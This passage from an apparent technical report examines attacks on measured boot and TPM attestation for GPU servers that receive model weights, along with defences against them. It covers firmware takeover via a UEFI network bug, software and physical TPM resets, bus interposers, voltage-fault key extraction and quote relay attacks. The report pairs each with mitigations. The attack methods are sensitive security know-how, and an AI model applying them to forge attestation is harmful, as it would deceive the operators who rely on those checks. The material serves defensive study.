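Measured boot is still worth keeping on despite these flaws. Without it, an intruder could replace the bootloader and leave no record, which is much easier than exploiting a memory error. But the flaws make a firmware update that fixes the measuring code as urgent as one that fixes Secure Boot.

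The same code also has a harmless failure that operators may mistake for an attack. If the log's memory is full, the firmware still extends the PCR but cannot save the entry, and it starts the program anyway to avoid blocking the boot. The log then lacks a measurement that the PCR includes, so the verifier's replay fails on a healthy host.

### DMA protection that exists only in the firmware's report

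The Dell log correctly recorded that DMA protection was off, but some firmware reports the protection as active when it is not.

CERT/CC described such a case in December 2025, affecting desktop motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Researchers at Riot Games found that the firmware reported DMA protection as active without properly setting up the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. A malicious card could therefore read or change memory during startup, before the operating system turned on its own protection.

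Firmware that wrongly treats the protection as active presumably does not add the warning entry to PCR 7, so a verifier that rejects hosts with that entry would accept these boards. The boot program's hash would be correct when measured, but a device that leaves no trace in any PCR would then change the program.

The affected boards are not GPU servers, and the attack CERT/CC described requires someone to install a card. But an intruder who had altered the firmware of a device already in a GPU server might not need to install anything. Linux starts too late to protect the bootloader, so checking whether it has enabled the IOMMU is not enough. The operator has to ask the server maker how it tested IOMMU protection during boot. Signed firmware reports from the GPUs and network cards also help, since a device running approved firmware is less likely to attack the host.

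### Refusing the vulnerable firmware

The verifier's best defense against CVE-2026-97631 is to check PCR 0. The firmware recorded its own identity there before the attacker could act, so the verifier can reject every host whose PCR 0 matches a vulnerable build. An attacker who takes over such a host can forge the kernel's hash but cannot make the old firmware look like the new one. The rejection rule must use PCR 0 or its log entries rather than the BIOS version that the operating system reports, because the attacker may control the operating system.

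The rule works only after the server maker has released a fixed version. The table shows the status as of 2 December 2026, from ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

| Supplier | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| EDK II | Merged on 15 October, included in release edk2-stable202611 |
| HPE | BIOS updates for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra, dated 11 to 13 November |
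| Supermicro | BIOS updates model by model, with many older boards "by request" only |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |

HPE's fix came about four weeks after the one in EDK II. Other makers may be much slower. ThreatRoundup cites Anthropic's estimate that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach deployed hardware. Each maker has to build and test its own firmware, and then operators have to restart the servers. Linux distributions also ship EDK II packages, but these update the firmware of virtual machines, not a physical server's BIOS.

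Until a fix arrives, an operator that refuses every vulnerable build might have no GPU servers left to use. ThreatRoundup lists public exploit code in three repositories but reports no attacks so far. It also cites Red Hat's assessment that this flaw does not expose hosts that boot from a local disk or are already running. The operator could therefore avoid the exposure by booting from a local disk when preparing a server.

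1. Install the host over an isolated provisioning network.
2. Turn PXE off, set the local disk as the only boot option and restart.
3. Request a quote from this second boot and ignore the record of the first.
4. Check that the reset count has gone up and that the boot entries in PCR 1 contain no network option.

In principle, the attacker cannot use this flaw to take over the firmware during the second boot, because the firmware never opens the vulnerable driver. If someone tampered with the installation, the uncompromised firmware measures the altered bootloader or kernel on the disk. If someone altered the BIOS as well, PCR 0 should differ. The remaining gap is that a BMC can usually trigger a single network boot without changing the normal settings, which may leave PCR 1 unchanged. The operator should test this on a spare host and check the log.

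For hosts that have no local disk and must boot over the network, ThreatRoundup recommends isolating the provisioning network and filtering out oversized ICMP error messages. Blocking all ICMP would be a mistake, because machines use it to find the largest packet a route can carry.

A version rule can exclude only firmware with flaws that somebody has reported. Verifiers that followed their policies correctly accepted firmware with this flaw for as long as they had been checking PCR 0. Anyone who found it privately during those years could have used it against any host running that firmware. Faisal reports Anthropic's warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. As AI models make these searches easier, operators should expect more such reports and be able to replace a whole fleet's firmware quickly.

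### Starting the chain later, or anchoring it in hardware

Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot make the first entry in PCR 0 more credible, which lets the verifier trust the version rule. They do not prevent the takeover, because the vulnerable network driver is part of the firmware the server maker signed.

A dynamic root of trust deals with a firmware takeover more directly by starting a new chain of measurements after the firmware has finished. An attacker who controls the firmware can either skip the dynamic launch, which leaves PCR 17 with all its bits set, or start the approved launch code, which the CPU then measures and protects. The attacker cannot put the approved value into PCR 17 and run something else, because ordinary software cannot reset that register.

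This works only if the verifier requires the approved value in PCR 17. If the value is optional, the attacker will skip the launch. System management mode remains a risk after the launch, but firmware normally locks that mode before it tries to boot, so an attacker who gets in through the PXE driver would probably need a second flaw to enter it.

The new chain also depends on the induction argument. It has fewer stages and leaves out the UEFI network code with the 18-year-old mistake, so there is less code in which one flaw can invalidate the record. But the launch code and the kernel also read untrusted input, and a memory error in either would create the same gap later in the chain.

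### Watching the firmware while it runs

PCRs normally record what the firmware loads. Peacock, the system by Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues whose quote protocol was described earlier, also records some of what the firmware does. An agent inside the UEFI firmware logs calls to the services that boot programs use, such as those for loading an image or changing a variable, and protects the log against later editing. A second agent, in the operating system, collects the log along with evidence from the TPM. A server then checks both and passes the events to the operator's security tools.

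In the researchers' tests, Peacock detected known firmware malware, including BlackLotus and LoJax. This is useful evidence because such malware often works by calling UEFI services at unusual times or in an unusual order, which a list of hashes does not show.

A normal log from Peacock is weaker evidence against an attack like Google's, which changed the firmware's code in memory. A direct write to memory does not have to go through any service that the agent watches. The agent also runs in the same memory as the firmware it monitors, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could try to disable the agent or feed it a normal-looking series of calls. Entries that the agent had already protected should survive, so the log may show what happened just before the takeover. A normal log therefore makes an attack less likely but cannot rule one out.

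A host cannot erase what a monitoring system on the provisioning network has recorded. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's model wrote detection rules along with its fix. If the monitoring system detects an oversized ICMP error going to a server during a network boot, the operator should keep that server out of service, even if its next quote passes, until it has fixed firmware and has restarted from a known disk image.

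## Attacks on the TPM chip, its wiring and its identity

Even if the firmware is sound, an attacker can try to clear the TPM's registers, change what the TPM receives, steal its keys, or pass off another machine's quote as this one's. How hard these attacks are depends largely on where the TPM is.

### Discrete, firmware and integrated TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the server board, and a bus (a set of signal lines) connects it to the CPU. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a protected processor inside the CPU package, such as the AMD Secure Processor. An integrated TPM, such as Microsoft's Pluton, is a dedicated security processor in the same package as the CPU.

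| Placement | What a physical attacker must reach | What a software attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | The bus or the reset line, both on the open board | A way to reset the chip separately from the CPU, or a flaw in the chip's code |
| Firmware | The CPU's power supply and the board's flash chip | A flaw in the protected processor or its TPM program |
| Integrated | Connections inside the chip casing | A flaw in the security processor's code |

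Measured boot relies on the wires outside a discrete TPM's package as well as on the chip inside it, and *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) calls discrete TPMs inherently insecure for this purpose. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) notes that they are reputed to be the most secure kind because their packages resist tampering. That resistance is a good reason to trust the chip with a private key, but it doesn't protect the wires. With an integrated TPM, the attacker has to dismantle the chip casing to reach the bus, which Lacko and Švenda describe as highly invasive and delicate.

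The endorsement certificate usually shows whether a server's TPM is a discrete chip or integrated into the CPU package or chipset. Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics make discrete chips, while a certificate from AMD or Intel normally means the TPM is integrated.

### Resetting the TPM without the host

PCRs 0 to 15 should reset only when the whole host restarts. An attacker who can reset the TPM alone can clear these registers while the altered system keeps running. The attacker can then extend them with the hashes from a normal boot's event log, in order, and the next quote passes verification.

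The first versions of this attack required physical access to the machine. In 2007 a researcher reset an early TPM by connecting its reset pin to ground, and later demonstrations did the same with a pair of tweezers. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues showed that software could also do it, using the sleep state in which a computer cuts power to almost everything except its memory. Before sleep, the operating system should command the TPM to save its registers, and on waking the firmware should command it to restore them. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip the save. The TPM 2.0 specification did not make clear what the firmware should do when there was no saved state, so the TPM could restart with cleared registers.

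The researchers could reset the TPM in all six TPM 2.0 computers they tested, from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS. On one Gigabyte machine the replay gave the wrong values, because the event log listed measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM. The attack failed on all five computers with older TPM 1.2 chips. Four of those chips stopped working until the next restart, and the fifth kept its values.

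A dynamic launch did not prevent the attack either. When the computer woke, Intel's launch code measured the loader tboot again, but that measurement left out some pointers in tboot's writable memory. An attacker who changed those pointers before the computer slept could control what tboot sent to the TPM. The researchers' patch for tboot fixed this. In 2018, Intel and Dell were preparing firmware updates for the main flaw. A later talk, *BitLeaker*, reported that the main flaw also affected firmware TPMs.

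MITRE's *CVE-2018-6622* lists no products and covers every firmware maker that interpreted the specification in a certain way, so an operator cannot use it to look up whether a particular server is affected. Han and colleagues call disabling sleep a "brutal and desperate remedy", which may be true for a laptop. A GPU server doesn't need to sleep, so the operator should disable sleep in the firmware settings.

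*TPM GPIO fail* (2024) describes another way to reset a TPM from software. On some Intel boards, the operating system can control the pin that resets a discrete TPM, and an attacker can use it to reset the TPM and then set the PCRs to any values. This also undermines Boot Guard where the maker has set it only to measure firmware, because altered firmware can run and then replace its own measurements. Firmware can prevent this by locking the pin during startup, but Kukri (2025), in *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms*, reported that the lock failed on many boards running the open-source firmware coreboot. Kaby Lake is an old processor generation, and the report does not show whether current GPU servers have the problem. The operator should ask the server maker whether running software can reset the TPM.

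A verifier may be able to detect these attacks from the reset count in the quote, since a separate reset should raise the count just as a restart does. Some servers reset more than once during a normal boot, so the operator first has to measure the usual increase on a healthy host.

### Listening to the bus and changing its traffic

Researchers were tapping the TPM's bus by 2005. An attacker who taps the bus can copy a disk key as the TPM sends it to the CPU, but cannot forge a quote that way because the private attestation key never leaves the chip.

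An interposer, a device that sits between the CPU and the TPM, is more dangerous for attestation. When the firmware sends the hash of an altered bootloader, the interposer can replace it with the approved hash. The TPM then produces a valid signature over the false record. The interposer can also imitate the CPU's privileged localities, because the TPM reads the locality from the bus. Lacko and Švenda say that inexpensive, open-source interposers already exist, including TPM Genie.

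TPM 2.0 can encrypt and authenticate parts of its traffic, which helps against eavesdropping if the software uses these features. Protecting the first measurements is harder, because the CPU needs a way to identify the right TPM before it has loaded much code.

Existing servers had no standard remedy for interposer attacks in 2026. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a technique for discrete TPMs that record the boot of a host CPU or a BMC. The May version was a release candidate, so buyers would need to ask whether a server implements it. Without it, the main protection is to control who can open the server. Firmware TPMs avoid these attacks because they have no exposed bus.

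### Stealing or faking the TPM's keys

The faulTPM attack targets AMD's firmware TPM, which keeps its permanent data, encrypted, in the same flash chip as the UEFI firmware. The encryption keys come from a secret unique to each CPU. Jacob and colleagues extracted that secret by disturbing the CPU's supply voltage at the right moment, which made the AMD Secure Processor malfunction. They could then decrypt everything the TPM had stored, regardless of the PCR values or passwords protecting it.

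The attack takes two to three hours of physical access. Afterwards, the attacker only needs to reread the flash chip to get newer data. The researchers used the attack to decrypt a disk. They did not forge a quote, but an attacker with the TPM's stored keys should be able to sign any PCR values on any computer. Stealing the keys is worse than a reset because the stolen identity keeps working after the server returns to service.

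The researchers told AMD, Microsoft and the developers of systemd's disk encryption tool about the attack, and discussed mitigations with them. These mitigations can make a stolen TPM state less useful for opening a disk, but they don't protect attestation. The researchers considered lost laptops, although earlier researchers had studied how physical attacks on the same AMD processor affect its protected virtual machines. Before relying on a firmware TPM against physical attack, a buyer should ask AMD whether the CPU model resists voltage faults.

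Two flaws published in August 2026 can be exploited without physical access. CERT/CC traces both to the TPM 2.0 reference code, which the Trusted Computing Group offers to manufacturers. The flaws threaten credential activation, the enrolment step in which a host proves that its attestation key is in a genuine TPM.

CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak. The TPM's decryption time depends slightly on the data, and an attacker who measures it can recover a secret that the verifier encrypted for the endorsement key. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the attacker can then enrol an attestation key kept in ordinary software. The group says that CVE-2026-6726, which works differently, also lets an attacker obtain credentials for a false key and forge PCR quotes with it. Exploiting either flaw requires elevated privileges on the host, which an intruder hiding from attestation probably already has.

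TechSpot reports that AMD confirmed both flaws affect its TPM implementation. Other manufacturers may have used the same code with different results. For an earlier flaw in that code, Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) said the effect on its products might be a temporary denial of service. An operator therefore needs each manufacturer's advisory.

The operator should update the TPM's firmware and then enrol each host once, from trusted software. If the verifier accepts only the enrolled attestation key, an intruder cannot register a false key later. Automatic re-enrolment would make this possible again, so a person should approve any re-enrolment.

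### Relaying an honest machine's quote

A relay attack works without tampering with any TPM. Suppose an intruder controls host 17, and host 18 is healthy. The verifier sends a nonce to host 17, which forwards it to host 18 and returns host 18's quote. The quote has a valid signature, the right nonce and approved measurements. *PRA-TLS* points out that the verifier has to know that the evidence came from the machine in the session, as well as that it is authentic.

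Enrolment only partly prevents this. If the verifier accepts any genuine TPM, the intruder can use a clean server bought for the purpose. A list of enrolled keys excludes that server, and checking host 17's quote against host 17's key also excludes host 18. But the intruder can still identify host 17 as host 18. The verifier then checks the quote against host 18's key, accepts it, and sends the model weights over a connection that ends at host 17.

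The verifier therefore has to bind the quote to the connection. With TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, both ends can derive a matching value from the secret of a completed session. The host puts this into the quote's nonce field:

`SHA-256(verifier's nonce || session value)`

In the relay, the verifier has one session with host 17, and host 17 has another with host 18. The session values differ, so host 18 signs the wrong hash and the verifier rejects it.

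This works only if host 18 calculates the hash itself. If its attestation program signs any nonce a caller supplies, the intruder can calculate the hash for the first session and submit it as an ordinary nonce. The operator should test for this, because a general-purpose quoting service is convenient and easy to leave open.

Neither check shows where the TPM is. Some discrete TPMs are on plug-in modules, so an attacker could move one to another server and feed it good measurements there. A physical inventory ties the chip's serial number to a chassis, but only as of the last inspection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a customer can at least check whose machine responded. The customer then relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from the hardware.

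### The flaw reported in July 2026

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (6 July 2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, in which a server presents attestation evidence while setting up an encrypted connection. The affected products use attested TLS with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the CPU protects from the host's software.

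The flaw is a relay problem, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while talking to another. The news report also calls it a diversion attack, but in a diversion the attacker steers the client to a different machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* had already described diversion attacks in Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) started from a version with those attacks fixed and still found relays.

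Researchers used ProVerif, a tool that searches a protocol's logic for attacks, to test seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during its setup, and all seven failed. Slides by Sardar (2026) show two attack patterns. If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine, as in the TPM case. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With a stolen copy of that key, the attacker presents the genuine machine's evidence and completes the connection alone.

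People disagree about how serious the second pattern is. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists extracting the private key as part of the attack, and *TEE Anchor* assumes that stealing it requires physical access. Sardar and colleagues describe other ways the key could leak, such as faulty random numbers or a mistake when software installs it. The attack is therefore harder than the news report suggests, but one leaked key should not let an attacker impersonate an attested machine.

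The researchers recommend requesting evidence after the connection is established, when the evidence can include a value derived from the shared secret. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system attests that the server's temporary key share came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds.

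Fixes arrived unevenly. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) list the affected versions of two of the products below.

| Product | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | First flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2; two more critical advisories followed in August |
| Privasys | Two libraries moved to attestation after connection setup in September; a related flaw affects enclave-os-virtual before tdx-v0.2.43 and its GPU build before tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 |
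| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Versions before 1.16.0 affected; Sardar and colleagues still listed the product as vulnerable in September |
| Meta's AI processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |

The research did not test TPM quotes, but a TPM system that puts only the hash of a TLS public key into its quote has the same weakness if software can copy the private key. Keeping that key inside the TPM is one remedy, and using the session value is another.

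### Which attacks matter where

In a guarded data centre that the operator owns, an attacker is most likely to come in over the network, so software resets, false enrolment and relays between hosts deserve the most attention. Physical attacks become realistic when a server is in transit or away for repair. The operator should inspect and re-enrol servers that return. The operator should also delete a server's keys from the verifier before selling the server.

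In a rented rack, the provider's staff and perhaps other customers can also reach the server. Fitting an interposer would normally interrupt the server, so an unexplained outage is a reason to withhold the weights until someone trusted has inspected the board. A locked cage and tamper-evident seals make that inspection more useful. If the provider won't allow inspections, the customer should treat a TPM quote as evidence only against tampering by remote intruders.

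If the operator is not trusted, a TPM quote proves very little, because the operator can fit an interposer, move the chip and write the inventory. A confidential virtual machine depends less on the operator because its evidence comes from the CPU, but two attacks from September 2026 show that this evidence can also be forged. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap memory interposer that takes minutes to install, and used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no hardware, in which a malicious host misdirects the memory traffic of AMD's security processor and can then forge valid reports.

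## Setting reference values and acting on the result

Before a verifier can check a host, someone has to define its approved states. For one server this is a short list of hashes, but a fleet has many acceptable states. Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial RAM disks. One hardware model then has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of PCR values, and five models have 360. Different kernel command lines increase the number further.

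### Why complete PCR values are hard to list

The numbers multiply because a list of complete PCR values needs an entry for every combination of components, while a list of individual components needs only one entry for each. In the same example, one model has 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 components to approve. If each of the five models has its own firmware and they share everything else, the list has (5 × 3) + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24 components, compared with 360 combinations. Real firmware produces several log entries per version, but these also add rather than multiply.

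The shorter list is less strict because it accepts any mixture of approved components, including a kernel and an initial RAM disk that nobody has tested together. A UKI avoids this untested pairing by putting both in one file. The operator can also allow fewer versions. With two firmware versions and two UKIs that the firmware starts directly, each model has four combinations, so five models have 20.

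Measuring the same components in a different order also changes a register's value. If a server's firmware can load four different card drivers in any order, PCR 2 has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible values. Unmitigated Risk cites the Trusted Computing Group's own specification, which accepts that operating system boot code may never produce a single "known good" value. The manual for systemd's pcrlock tool warns that certain machines measure current CPU voltages and temperatures into PCRs 1 and 3, so no fixed value can work for those registers on those machines.

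Undocumented vendor entries make it hard to predict a value before a host has booted. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel shares the method behind Boot Guard's measurements only under a non-disclosure agreement, and a management processor in Intel's chipsets adds entries that outsiders cannot evaluate without Intel's private documents. Open firmware is easier to study, but the Dasharo firmware project says the event log is rarely enough to explain every measurement.

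### Four kinds of policy

Unmitigated Risk ranks four policies from the strongest and most expensive to the weakest and cheapest.

| Policy | What the verifier accepts | Upkeep | Effect of a firmware update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact PCR match | PCR values on a fixed list | A new value for every combination | The host fails until the list has its new values |
| Event log rules | A log that replays correctly and whose entries satisfy the rules | New hashes, and a parser for each vendor's format | The host fails until the rules allow the new firmware |
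| Signed baseline | Any PCR values that a trusted key has signed | A new signature for every approved state | The host fails until the security team signs its new state |
| Identity only | Any host with an enrolled TPM | A list of TPMs | None: the host passes with any firmware |

A signed baseline can be as strict as a fixed list because it can contain exactly the same PCR values. How the two compare is still debatable, because with a signed baseline the verifier trusts a signing key, and whoever controls that key can approve anything. The advantage of a signed baseline is that the team can approve a new state without reconfiguring every verifier.

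An event log rule that checks a property, such as whether Secure Boot is on, keeps working after a firmware update without new reference values. Unmitigated Risk also says this of event log rules in general, but if a rule checks firmware hashes, someone still has to add the new hashes. A rule that skipped the firmware hashes would avoid this work, but would also accept altered firmware.

Rules about properties can be too loose. Intel recommends checking the Secure Boot state in the log without requiring a particular value of PCR 7, which lets a host install a new revocation list and still pass. But if the verifier checks only that Secure Boot is on, an intruder could add their own certificate to db, sign a malicious bootloader and pass as well. The rules should also cover the PK, KEK and db entries and require a minimum dbx version.

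The open-source verifier Keylime has a default policy called `accept-all`, which ignores the contents of the log, according to Keylime's *Use Measured Boot*. If the reference file is also empty, the verifier doesn't replay the log either. Every host on a dashboard could therefore be passing only because nobody has written a policy.

Keylime can generate a first policy from the log of a running host. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that such a policy is very strict, and that a kernel or system update will make the host fail attestation. The operator then has to loosen the policy by hand. Keylime's example policy is a reasonable starting point. It checks whether Secure Boot is on and compares the kernel command line with a pattern, so it can apply to many different hosts.

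### Matching the policy to the register

Few operators should use one policy for every PCR. The following assignment suits a typical accelerator host.

| PCR | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact match | Identical hosts share a value, and it should change only with the firmware |
| 1 | Rules for boot entries and important settings | Network addresses and sensor readings can change the value |
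| 2 | Rule that every driver has an approved hash, in any order | Cards may load in a different order |
| 3 and 6 | Exact match if the log has only separators | Other contents may be unstable or undocumented |
| 4 | Rule that every program has an approved hash | An extra boot attempt changes the value |
| 5 | Usually none | Partition tables contain random identifiers |
| 7 | Rules for Secure Boot, its keys and DMA protection | A revocation update changes the value |
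| 8 and 9 | Rules for GRUB's commands and files | Small menu changes alter the values |
| 10 | Rules with a list of approved file hashes | Programs start in a different order at each boot |
| 11 | Exact match or signed baseline | The build server can calculate the value |
| 12 | Exact match with the value for no outside command line | Any other value means that somebody added one |
| 14 | Rule that allows only listed Machine Owner Keys | Hosts with signed drivers may need a key |
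| 15 | Exact match with one value per host | It contains the machine's identity |

The operator also has to allow for the boot phases that systemd adds to PCR 11. Keylime therefore lets a policy leave PCR 11 out of the replay to prevent false alarms, but the operator still has to check the register's complete value.

An identity-only check is a useful first step because it lets the verifier load the right host's reference values. It is also enough to confirm that a server returning from repair still has its original TPM, but it gives no evidence about any PCR.

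### Sealing secrets to PCRs

A TPM can also enforce a policy by itself. To seal a secret, the operator has the TPM encrypt it together with a condition on the PCRs. The TPM releases the secret only if the condition holds. Sealing can be used to unlock a disk at startup or protect the host's network key.

The TPM compares whole PCR values and can't read an event log, so it cannot apply a rule such as "Secure Boot is on". The operator must again account for every accepted combination of measured components, and a mistake has worse consequences than a failed remote check. For example, if the operator seals a disk key to one value of PCR 0 and then updates the firmware, the host cannot unlock its disk. Every sealed disk therefore needs a recovery key that the operator keeps somewhere else.

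One way around this is to seal the secret to a public key. The host gives the TPM a signed list of expected PCR values, and the TPM releases the secret if the signature is valid and the current values match. A systemd documentation patch distributed by AlmaLinux recommends this over sealing directly to PCR values, though according to the accompanying note it is hard to do correctly.

Old signatures stay valid, which an attacker can exploit. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) explains the attack on openSUSE, a Linux distribution that kept the signed list on an unencrypted partition. An attacker copies the list with the matching kernel and initial RAM disk, and waits for someone to publish a flaw in that kernel. The attacker then restores all three, and the TPM unlocks the disk for the vulnerable kernel. The operator could prevent this by creating a new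 signing key and re-enrolling every device, but would have to repeat the work each time.

Storing the policy in the TPM's own permanent memory solves the problem, because a new policy replaces the old one and an old copy on disk has no effect. The TPM must support version 1.38 of the specification, which dates from 2016. openSUSE uses this method by default where it can, and Planas says the next version of its boot tool will drop the signed lists. For a GPU server with a recent TPM, the stored policy is the better choice.

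systemd's pcrlock tool creates such policies, although its manual still calls the tool experimental. It predicts the PCR values for every approved combination of components. If the log contains an entry that it does not recognise, it leaves that PCR out of the policy, which avoids locking the operator out but also weakens the protection. The operator should therefore look at which PCRs the finished policy includes. A firmware update takes four steps.

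1. Run `systemd-pcrlock unlock-firmware-code`, which removes the expected measurements for PCRs 0 and 2.
2. Run `systemd-pcrlock make-policy` to store a policy without those registers.
3. Install the new firmware and restart.
4. Run `lock-firmware-code` and `make-policy` again to record the new measurements and restore the full policy. A systemd service can do the recording automatically at startup.

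Between steps 2 and 4, the TPM releases the secret no matter which firmware is running, and step 4 then approves that firmware. If an intruder altered the firmware during this interval, step 4 would automatically approve the altered version. To prevent this, the operator can leave the automatic service off and have the remote verifier check PCR 0 before step 4.

### Where reference values come from

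The best source is a signed statement from the company that made the component. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a format for boot firmware. A reference integrity manifest (RIM) consists of a signed base file and one or more support files. The base file identifies the maker and the firmware version, and contains a hash of each support file. The support files hold the reference values in one of three forms:

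- **PCR values.** These must cover at least PCRs 0 to 7. They show that something differs but not what.
- **A complete event log.** It covers the same registers and lets the verifier compare individual entries, so the specification recommends it over bare PCR values.
- **Partial event logs.** Each file covers one PCR, and may list only the entries that its signer is willing to vouch for.

Partial logs are useful because several companies work on a server before the operator receives it. In the specification's example, a manufacturer signs values for PCRs 0, 6 and 7. A reseller then adds a network card, which changes PCR 2, and signs a supplementary manifest for that register alone. If two signers give different values for the same entry, the verifier chooses between them according to its own policy.

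The manufacturer must produce a new RIM for every firmware update. Servers keep their RIMs on the boot disk's EFI system partition, and resellers are not allowed to delete old ones, because they can help in a later investigation. The disk may therefore still hold a validly signed RIM for outdated firmware, so the verifier should use its own list of accepted RIMs rather than accept any that the host supplies.

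CoRIM, which NVIDIA uses for its switch trays and network devices, covers more kinds of hardware. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a compact binary format that a manufacturer, distributor or device owner can sign. A CoRIM can require a minimum security version, which lets newer firmware pass without a new entry. It can also describe states that the verifier should reject. The 1 November version was still a draft in the working group's last round of comments, so verifier software may need changes before the standard is final.

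A format for reference values helps only if manufacturers publish values in it. The standard for network equipment by Fedorkow and colleagues requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values, but Unmitigated Risk reported in April 2026 that most manufacturers publish none and that no public database of good TPM measurements exists. Published values may also cover only part of the boot, as those in NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) do for the switch tray.

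Unmitigated Risk also proposes a transparency log, a public list where makers could add reference values but not remove any. A maker that gave one customer a different set of values would then leave a public trace. Google already runs such a log for the factory software of its Pixel phones. No comparable log is in wide use for server firmware.

Most operators therefore have to capture some values themselves. For the operating system, the build server can calculate the values before any host boots. For firmware, the operator needs a reference host in a known state:

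1. Install the firmware from the maker's signed package, including the firmware of the add-in cards.
2. Set the approved BIOS options and restart twice, since the first boot may produce unusual entries.
3. Save the quote and the event log, and read the log for disabled protections, as on the Dell server.
4. Repeat this on a second host of the same model, preferably from a different delivery.
5. Explain every difference between the two logs before approving either.

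Trust on first use does not establish a known state beforehand, so it detects only changes made after the first boot. *Yes for DRM* (Cyberax, 2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, argues that a determined cheater in computer games can subvert the machine during installation, so there is never a clean state to compare with. Someone tampering with a server in the supply chain could do the same.

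Comparing new servers with one another makes trust on first use much safer. If 99 of 100 new servers have the same PCR 0 and one differs, the operator should investigate that one before approving it. Agreement among all 100 is good evidence against tampering with individual servers, but it would not reveal firmware altered at the factory, because all 100 would then match.

### Who should set them

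Ideally, each reference value comes from whoever knows the component best. Birkholz and colleagues say this about supply chains, but it also applies within an organisation. The firmware maker supplies the firmware hashes, the build system supplies the values for the UKI, and the inventory supplies the identities of the TPM and GPUs.

Someone other than the person who changes the firmware should sign each change to the reference values, and the verifier should record who signed. In a rented data centre, the model owner should run the verifier or at least hold the signing key, because the provider is one of the parties being checked.

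Critics have objected to this last arrangement since the technology was new. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schoen (2003) argued that attestation can protect a computer against its owner. Without attestation, a website can't reliably tell which browser a visitor uses, so it can't force anyone to use a particular one. In 2003, customers whose bank demanded Microsoft's browser could set another browser to imitate it. Attestation would let the bank detect the imitation. The owner could still change the software, but other computers might then refuse to interact with that computer.

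In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed a remedy that would let the owner, and nobody else, make the machine give an inaccurate report. The owner could still find out whether an intruder had changed the software, but outsiders could no longer use the report to dictate what the owner ran. The companies resisted the idea.

The Trusted Computing Group responded to the worry about coercion in an early best-practices document, which called forcing people to use the TPM an inappropriate use of the technology. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) replied that it is extremely hard to define when somebody is forced, since a dominant company can leave people with little choice. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* (2011) lists owner control among the group's goals, but this does not bind the companies that write the policies.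 The use that Schoen feared now exists in a mild form. According to *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), the game Valorant uses TPM attestation to detect cheating on players' own computers.

Defenders reply that the owner remains in control. bluca (2025), in *systemd's Image Obsession Misses the Forest for the Files*, points out that the chain of checks starts from the db and MOK lists, which the owner can edit. An engineer at Amutable likewise said, in a Hacker News discussion posted by hornedhob, that the company's plans for attestation rely on users having full control of their keys. This is a good answer to the fear that owners will be unable to run their own software, but it does not address Schoen's point about what other parties will accept.

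How strongly the objection applies to GPU servers depends on who owns them. An operator that checks its own fleet is both owner and verifier, so nobody is being coerced. In a rented data centre, the model owner wants evidence that the provider, who owns the servers, cannot falsify. Owner Override would let the provider sign a false report, so the model owner would have no reason to ask for one. Both sides are businesses that can negotiate, which makes this arrangement easier to defend than one imposed on a home user.

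Manufacturers could still gain too much control. If an operator fixes a bug in open-source boot firmware before the server maker does, but its customers accept only the maker's manifests, the safer host fails attestation. Both RIM and CoRIM allow owners to sign their own reference values, so a customer can accept the operator's signature for that component. Contracts should specify whose signatures the verifier accepts and how quickly it will accept an urgent fix.

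### NVIDIA's Infra Controller

NVIDIA's Infra Controller uses trust on first use. It checks a host when the host joins the site and again when a tenant returns it.

1. The host starts the inspection image, scout, which asks the controller to register the machine and sends the TPM's endorsement certificate.
2. The controller checks this certificate against the manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed, and sends a challenge that requires the TPM.
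3. Scout returns the answer and the PCR values.
4. The controller assigns the host to a profile, which consists of the maker, the product name and the BIOS version. It then looks for a matching set of golden values, called a bundle, for that profile.
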